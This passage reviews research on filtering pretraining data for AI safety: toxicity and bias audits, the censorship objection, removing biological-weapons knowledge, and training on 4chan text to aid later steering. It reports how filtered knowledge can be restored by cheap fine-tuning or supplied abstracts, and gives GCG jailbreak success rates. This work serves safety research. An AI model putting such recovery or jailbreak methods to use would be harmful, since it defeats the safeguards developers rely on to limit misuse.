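Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but it also made models worse at recognising toxic text. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output after harmless openings by more than a quarter and lowered recognition by 1.6 points. Tightening the threshold to 0.3 cut toxic output by another third but lowered recognition by three more points, nearly all on the two test sets that people had written to fool classifiers. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxicity didn't make up for the removal of toxic text from pretraining. On the Pile, the strictest filter had a weaker effect, reducing toxic output after harmless openings only from 44.4 to 31.4 per cent.

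Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering may come from having less text. I doubt this fully explains the loss, because a quality filter that removed 54 per cent of C4 raised the average score by 0.7 per cent.

The same quality filter also made toxic output more common. One likely reason is that it favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and books had more profanity and sexual content than any other part of the Pile. But removing the highest-quality text also made toxic output more common, so that can't be the full explanation.

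The fall in toxic output probably overstates how well the filter works, since Perspective both selected the text to delete and scored the results. A model trained without the text that Perspective flags will tend not to produce such text, but it may still produce the kinds of harm that Perspective misses. Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective misses about half of toxic web pages. Each setting also had only one training run. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise recognising toxicity over preventing it in pretraining, because later training can suppress toxic output.

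Later work mostly strengthens that conclusion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that not filtering at all can work best, given enough compute and a large enough model. Reflection found a similar pattern when it tested how much English web text to keep. Its smallest test models did best with the top three of twenty quality tiers, and its largest with the top six. These results concern general performance, not conduct, but they suggest that strict filtering hurts large models more than small ones. Li, Chen and colleagues, who mixed 4chan posts into C4, go further and argue that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards.

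*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a reason why models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. A model trained without medical text can identify such text by its unfamiliar words. But toxic text consists largely of words the model has also seen in harmless contexts, so it's harder to recognise without examples.

### Whose text the filters remove

A filter's mistakes are concentrated in certain topics, although the arithmetic above assumed that it was equally likely to flag any harmless document. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages that C4's blocklist had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

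They also used a statistical model, trained on 60 million geolocated tweets, to guess the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages that this model labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2 per cent of White-aligned pages. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur on removed pages. In a sample of removed pages that they read, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They advise against using blocklists at all.

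The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model and showed some of the pages it had picked out to three native speakers of African American Language. The speakers found features of the language in fewer than half of those pages, and in only 23 per cent of the pages the model was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of the 42 per cent was probably not dialect.

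The direction of the bias is better supported. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in song lyrics and social media posts. But keeping more web text wouldn't necessarily represent speakers of African American Language well. Annotators judged that over a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to imitate, although they seldom agreed on which ones.

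The bias also depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the people named in samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. A word blocklist removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Perspective removed between 0.11 and 0.13 per cent of mentions of every group. A quality filter removed more mentions of Western men (45 per cent) than of Western women (33 per cent).

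Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The word blocklist flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5 per cent of those with cisgender mentions. For women and men the figures were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of all such mentions a developer would lose. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5 per cent) than of the cisgender ones (5.7 per cent).

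Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the filters had flagged. One of these, flagged by a toxicity classifier, described scraping rough skin off a wart. An advert for cannabis sweets passed all four filters. The 88.5 per cent is close to the 85 per cent in the worked example partly by luck, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

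None of these audits involved training a model on the filtered text, so they can't show how removing text affects a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues expect models to do worse on text by and about the affected groups. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, made models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities.

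### The censorship objection

These biases are accidental, but someone could also build a filter to silence a group or an opinion. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for making models safe can also be used for censorship. A filter removes whatever its owner defines as harmful. A keyword list can remove mentions of a massacre as easily as slurs, and a good classifier can remove a point of view. The resulting gaps are hard to repair, because a model can't supply the missing facts unless later training or the prompt provides them. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that filtering pretraining data is the most expensive form of control, since it requires training a model from scratch.

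Ball and Hackemann draw their main evidence from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic material and compiling keywords for offences such as "inciting the subversion of state power". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also occur in models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese state's influence over the text available in that script.

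This evidence shows that governments use data filtering, but not that safety research gave them the means. Keyword lists are much older than language models, and a government can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann point out. Research probably helps censors more by producing classifiers that recognise ideas. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, has a category for politically sensitive topics. That category accounted for 22.8 per cent of the model's unsafe verdicts on sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged. A developer who ran Qwen3Guard over a corpus could delete political text along with instructions for crime.

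Ball and Hackemann think alignment research should continue. They point to suicides that reports have linked to badly aligned chatbots, the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage that more autonomous systems could do. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues show that filtering reduces toxic output before any post-training. Filtering is useful for both censorship and safety because it shapes a model more deeply than post-training, which users can get around with clever prompts or undo with further training.

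Ball and Hackemann propose more competition between models, tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of training data and alignment policies, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure would matter most for filtering, since users can't easily tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge is accidental or intended by its developers. Dodge and colleagues could work out what C4's blocklist had removed because they had versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist applied. Most of the developers in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey did not release the scripts that would let anyone make the same comparison.

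## Filtering dangerous knowledge compared with filtering bad conduct

Models trained with the strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried still sometimes wrote toxic text after harmless openings. Filters aimed at dangerous knowledge have done better. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the model's margin over random guessing fell by a third, while its useful abilities survived. OpenAI has used a similar filter for an open-weight model it released. The model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

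Open-weight models are the main reason for filtering dangerous knowledge. Anyone can download their parameters and fine-tune away the refusals that post-training added. Teaching a model facts it never learned is harder.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data rich in science and instructions. The models differed in how much text related to biological threats the team had removed from their training data. To avoid handling real hazards, the team used proxy knowledge, fairly harmless facts from the same areas of biology.

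The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the sensitive topics. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that keeps or deletes it. About 92 per cent of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

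The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and deletes everything it catches, or 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses both stages in midtraining. Another variant, which used the classifier throughout at an ordinary threshold, deleted only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents. The strong filter therefore probably deletes several harmless documents for each relevant one, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little.

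The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. A model can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of the four options, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In a harder version, the model never sees the options side by side. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

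| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Only the scores on the harder version fell to about chance. The multiple-choice scores stayed nine or ten points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at picking the right option from four. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop. But the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scores higher on the same multiple-choice questions, at 65 per cent.

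The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. The filtered models lacked some facts but could still read a scientific text and answer questions about it, a skill that a model can learn from almost any subject. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, although its user could also run the search without the model.

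Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful topics, stopped models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues also found no convincing benefit from adding false biology documents to the training data, compared with filtering alone.

### How long the ignorance lasts

To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on the papers the benchmark was based on. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

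O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as the extent of the resistance they found. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same number as the amount of training needed to recover the filtered knowledge, and estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could do this for under 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much, but they expect the dataset to be harder to obtain, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars.

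Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt larger models more than smaller ones, but only on viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars, even for the largest model.

Estimates of durability also depend heavily on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. Their largest model then needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, some 3,000 times fewer tokens than in the Deep Ignorance attack. Matching the loss is probably much easier than relearning facts, because a model can lower its loss by picking up the vocabulary and style of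 medical papers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains how slowly the Deep Ignorance models recover.

Once every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a selection of the deleted documents. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on other text hardly changed.

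### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole news report about farming, even if only one sentence is about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology.

To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues also used one to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They ran text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked out 600 latents that respond to medical content. A token counts as medical if at least two of these latents are at least four standard deviations more active on it than usual. They then extend the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical latent is active, so that it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter".

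This procedure takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on its labels. The classifier processes text in both directions because a word like "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term, depending on the surrounding words.

They tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads a medical token, but that token's term drops out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the token in the input, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences intact, but the model may still learn some medicine from reading the masked words.

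For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. Rathi and Radford measure the medical loss by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one. It would need about a thirtieth of the computation used for their largest document-filtered model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and only 1/7,000 of that used for the model trained with token removal. The second ratio is probably an extrapolation, since their largest model seems to have used only about a thousand times as much computation as their smallest.

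The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one began its answer to a health question with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters when they removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. However, they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suspect that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from the remaining text. A larger model would already have learned that, so it would gain more from text about the subject itself.

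Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, and therefore unfiltered, the filter lost most of its effect. On the subjects it was meant to remove, the model did as well as an unfiltered one that had completed 85 per cent of its training.

Studies disagree about how much token filtering adds to durability. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal took roughly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found an advantage of only 1.3 to 2.2 times, in models of up to a billion parameters. The advantage grew with model size in their experiments, so the difference in scale may explain some of the disagreement.

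### Why conduct may be different

O'Brien and colleagues were puzzled that their filter worked so well, because in earlier studies, filtering toxic and generally harmful text had sometimes made models easier to push into complying with harmful requests. This happened with Maini and colleagues' SafeLM models and in Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

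The difference between filtering dangerous knowledge and filtering bad conduct may lie in what a model needs to misbehave. A dangerous fact is precise and appears in a small part of the corpus. A model that has never read which mutation changed a particular virus is unlikely to guess it. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request don't require precise knowledge. A model that can write an angry letter and follow instructions can probably write a threatening one, even if it has never seen an example. Maini and Li and their colleagues add that a model may need some understanding of harm to refuse harmful requests. The evidence for these two separate claims is uneven.

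The best-supported claim is that facts depend on specific text. *Bergson* (2026) reports fine-tuning the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, mostly about the removed biology, and estimating how much each token contributed to the benchmark score. Retraining without the most influential 10 per cent of tokens raised the benchmark loss 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10 per cent. However, facts learned in pretraining may be spread over more text than facts learned in fine-tuning.

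There is less evidence that a model can assemble bad conduct from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two SafeLM models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on filtered data and one not. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was easier to corrupt with prompts that contained examples of harmful compliance. These results match their prediction but don't show where the compliance came from.

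*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using image generation. The researchers trained the same model on sets of pictures with different shares of unsafe images. When the training set contained no images that their classifier had flagged, 16.6 per cent of the outputs were still unsafe, almost all of them in response to prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed their share of the training data, but hate and self-harm did not. This fits the distinction between knowledge and conduct fairly well, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like but could compose a hateful scene from ordinary parts. However, the component that interprets the prompts had its own earlier training, which complicates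 the result. Replacing it with a safety-trained version reduced unsafe outputs to 9.6 per cent.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if it knows little about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

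Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeds by noticing unfamiliar words, which toxic text mostly lacks. In line with this, their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole field, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous questions within it. The evidence that models need toxic examples is still mostly about recognizing toxicity, and a model that fails to label an insult could still decline to write one.

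Filter quality could also explain part of the contrast. The Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test, whereas Perspective API caught about half of toxic pages. Roland and colleagues' experiment with missing labels suggests that a filter that misses half of the targeted material may achieve little, even when that material is factual knowledge. Poor filters are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since unsafe images persisted after four classifiers had screened the data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove a body of facts and a kind of conduct from the same corpus with equally accurate filters. Rathi and Radford expect their results to carry over to undesirable character traits, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that they won't.

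## Leaving toxic text in so that it can be controlled later

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output straight after pretraining, but most people use a model only after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues therefore compared training corpora by how toxic a model remains after a developer has tried to make it less toxic. Before any such treatment, a model trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data was more toxic than one trained on none, but after most of the treatments they tried, it was clearly less toxic.

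The idea came from research on what post-training fails to remove. Li and colleagues cite evidence that methods such as DPO bypass but do not erase the mechanism that produces toxic text. They argue that if the mechanism will survive anyway, it may be better to give the model a clear concept of toxicity that later training can act on. They point out that people often cause offence because they don't know how many things can offend, and hypothesise that a model likewise has to recognise toxicity in order to avoid it.

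### Superposition and entanglement

Whether a concept counts as clear here depends on geometry. A feature is anything a model represents internally, such as that a text is in French or that it insults someone, and many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space. A model has more features than dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles, and researchers call the resulting overlap superposition. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) explains why this overlap would arise. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are *nearly* at right angles, so the benefit of storing extra features usually outweighs the slight interference between them.

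Superposition makes steering less precise. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medical language, then pushing the activations away from toxicity also changes how the model writes about medicine. Li and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call entanglement. For feature i it is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length one, so that the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares a line with another feature has an entanglement of 1. The measure ignores the sign because two opposite directions are as hard to separate as two identical ones: pushing towards one means pushing away from the other.

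Reducing one feature's entanglement can increase that of others. For example, three features spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 10 degrees apart and the third is as far from both as possible, the third feature's entanglement drops to 0.09, but that of the other two rises to 0.98.

There is also a limit on how well any arrangement can do. For N directions in M dimensions, the Welch bound states that the largest entanglement is at least

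√((N − M) / ((N − 1)·M))

With 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Real models have many more dimensions. If a model had 100,000 features (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one) and 1,024 dimensions, the bound would be about 0.03. But the bound only describes the best case, and training may not find a good arrangement.

### A toy model with one scarce source

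Li and colleagues trained tiny language models on artificial sequences to see how the amount of data affects entanglement. The sequences came from three sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule. Each source produced four distinct sequences, which gave 12 features in all, but the models' activations had only four dimensions. One source supplied less data than the other two. The researchers varied how much less and trained ten models at each setting.

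Features from the two common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The scarce source's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward that level as the source supplied more data. Li and colleagues suggest that something similar happens to toxicity in a filtered corpus. If the model sees few toxic texts, its representation of toxicity may overlap with those of unrelated, more common concepts, and strong steering against toxicity would then damage its general ability.

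The toy models used their space poorly. Twelve directions can fit into four dimensions with no entanglement above 0.5, so a value of 0.8 partly reflects how these small networks learn. The experiment supports the claim that scarcity makes a feature harder to isolate, but it can't show how little toxic text counts as scarce in a real corpus.

### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The posts made up from zero to 25 per cent of the training data, in steps of five percentage points, and the researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds. They describe 25 per cent as deliberately exaggerated and don't recommend it.

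The amount of C4 was the same for every model, so none could do worse because it had less clean text. But the models with more 4chan were therefore trained on more text overall. Li and colleagues compared general knowledge at equal token counts and found little difference, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranging from 31.2 per cent without 4chan to 32.8 per cent when 4chan made up 20 per cent of the training data. They report no such comparison for steering, so some of the later gains could in principle come from the extra text.

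They used probes to look for the model's concept of toxicity. A probe is a simple linear classifier that takes a model's activations as input. If it can tell toxic texts from harmless ones, the activations contain that information in a form that a single direction can capture. The researchers used 8,960 texts from Toxigen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and tested it on texts not used in its training.

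On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one with none (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model.

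### How toxic the models were after treatment

The steering method, inference-time intervention, uses the 30 attention heads whose probes are most accurate. As the model generates text, the method shifts those heads' activations away from toxicity by an amount the developer chooses. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of steering. They also tried prompting the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and DPO on general preference data.

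They gave the models 3,000 openings each from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment impaired general language modelling. The table compares the model trained only on C4 ("clean") with the one whose data was 10 per cent 4chan.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
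|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
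| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model on both tests. After any of the treatments, it is less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Weak steering barely lowers the clean model's Toxigen score but cuts the 4chan model's by two thirds, with almost no rise in loss.

Strong steering gives the lowest toxicity score, 2.6, but makes the model worse at predicting text. Its loss of 3.23 means that it gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 per cent, as a geometric average, compared with 7 per cent before steering. A model may also get a lower toxicity score simply because less of its output makes sense.

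The same steering strength raises the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan model still does better, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scores 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, the clean model does slightly better at the same settings, with 13.3 against 14.3 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model does modestly better there only under weak steering. The texts for the probes also came from Toxigen, which may be why steering works so well on it.

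The benefit also depends on the type of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning leaves the two models within about two points of each other on both tests. The gap is much larger with DPO, which shows that the benefit isn't limited to steering. DPO also does better than medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts while raising the loss far less. The gap may be larger because DPO trains the model on rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so a model that can already distinguish toxic text can learn more from each pair. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

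More toxic text isn't always better. Under steering, toxicity on Toxigen was lowest with 10 per cent 4chan and rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. The fine-tuned models show a similar curve:

| Share of 4chan | Toxigen after fine-tuning | Toxigen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
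| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The toy experiment does not explain the rise, because more data only helped in that experiment. A simple possibility is that the model becomes steadily more likely to write toxic text as it sees more of it, while its ability to recognise such text levels off. Li and colleagues leave the question open and advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

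They also tested jailbreaks, using an attack called GCG that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 per cent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 per cent. That gap of 15 requests out of 200 could easily be chance, and strong steering is the setting that harms the 4chan model most, so this is weak evidence that toxic text makes a model harder to attack.

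### Why the toxic text might have helped

The results fit the idea that a model has to recognise toxicity to avoid it, but steering is a poor test of this. The developer uses a probe to find the direction and a program to steer the model away from it, so the model doesn't need to be able to use the concept by itself. The instruction in the prompt is a better test, because following it depends on what the model takes "toxic" to mean. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction nearly halved the 4chan model's toxicity score but made no difference to the clean model's.

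There is good evidence for one link in the argument, that a feature is easier to steer if the activations separate it well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, examined six models on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the difference between the average activations for desired and undesired answers, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. The ratio correlated with how well steering worked, at between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model.

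Bhattarai and Alhanai also give a reason to doubt that lower entanglement is the cause. They built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of every feature. The ratio had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the greatest overlap between any two features, but a 0.91 correlation with how closely the estimated steering direction matched the true one. If so, toxic training text would help because developers can locate the direction more accurately, and the direction's overlap with other features would matter less. The test isn't decisive, because they measured overlap across the whole set of features, whereas entanglement concerns one feature at a time. Li and colleagues never measured entanglement in Olmo-1B itself, which would have required knowing the model's other features.

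The choice of 4chan could also matter. Toxic posts from a single forum share slang, formatting and subjects, so a model can learn them as one distinct voice. In the mixture formula, a distinct voice is easy to suppress because few harmless texts depend on it. Toxic pages in an ordinary crawl come from many kinds of site and often use polite language, so a model may not be able to separate them as well. The probes provide some evidence that the model learned more than the forum's style, because they performed better on machine-written statements that don't imitate 4chan posts. An experiment with the same amount of toxic text from many sources would help show whether using a single forum affected the result.

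C4 was also unusually clean to begin with. Its word blocklist had left few slurs in the data, so the model trained without 4chan had little chance to learn them. Many developers filter less strictly, and their models may already learn much of what the 4chan posts added. The result therefore supports relaxing strict filters more than it supports adding hate speech to a normal web corpus.

These results cover only one trait, scored by one imperfect classifier. The recognition hypothesis doesn't seem to hold for factual knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on models that had never trained on medical tokens, and the gap shrank as the models grew. This may not apply to insults, which mostly lack the unfamiliar vocabulary that makes medical text easy to identify.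 Stories about badly behaved AI could likewise teach a model either to misbehave or to recognise misbehaviour.

### Whether larger models need the extra text

The largest training set in the experiment had 25.7 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with raw toxic text in a much larger model, but several studies suggest how the effect might change with scale.

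Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how often a model has to see facts before it stores them in a simple linear form. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they looked for one linear transformation that maps each musician's representation to that of the right instrument. They then edited the representation of Miles Davis, for example, and checked whether the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of such edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the paired names appeared together in the training data.

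A relation became almost perfectly linear once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (which has 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. A model can also answer correctly about a relation that isn't close to linear. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although star and constellation names appeared together only about 21 times and the edits worked 44 per cent of the time.

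If toxicity works the same way, a large model should need fewer toxic examples than a small one, and the number of examples should matter rather than their share of the corpus. The 10 per cent mixture contained about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. Mendu and colleagues classified 0.3 per cent of pages in both C4 and FineWeb as toxic because of hate or violence. At that rate, and assuming toxic pages are of average length, the web text in Olmo 3's corpus would include roughly 13 billion such tokens, about six times the amount of 4chan text in the mixture, though a much smaller share. A developer working at this scale might already have enough toxic text without adding any.

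But Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, and their thresholds probably don't carry over to toxicity, which is much less well defined than the instrument a musician plays. By the same rough calculation, even the clean Olmo-1B model was trained on about 60 million tokens of hateful or violent pages, far beyond any threshold in the thousands, and the 4chan posts still improved its probes. Merullo and colleagues' finding is also a correlation, because they counted text in existing corpora and didn't train models on altered ones.

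*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between data and model size. In its account, a language model recalls a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other stored facts. More text about a topic strengthens the signal, and more parameters weaken the interference. If this also applies to toxicity, larger models would benefit less from extra toxic text.

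Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They took 17 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during pretraining and looked for directions in its activations that correspond to four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each snapshot, they had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The effect of the "evil" direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, which is less text than any of the Olmo-1B models were trained on. Directions from these early snapshots could still steer the finished assistant, although later ones had a stronger effect.

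A 7-billion-parameter model can form a usable direction for malice from its ordinary training data, which weakens the case for adding more toxic text but doesn't refute it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly tested whether they could make a model behave worse, and removing a trait cleanly may be harder than bringing it out. They also didn't vary the training data, so they can't tell whether extra toxic text would have improved the directions.

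*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, comes closest to a larger version of the experiment. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, as the recognition hypothesis would predict. But the other models had seen harmful material in rewritten or labelled form, along with examples of refusals. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about harm from the effect of examples of good conduct that the safe-only model lacked.

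### Depending on control after pretraining

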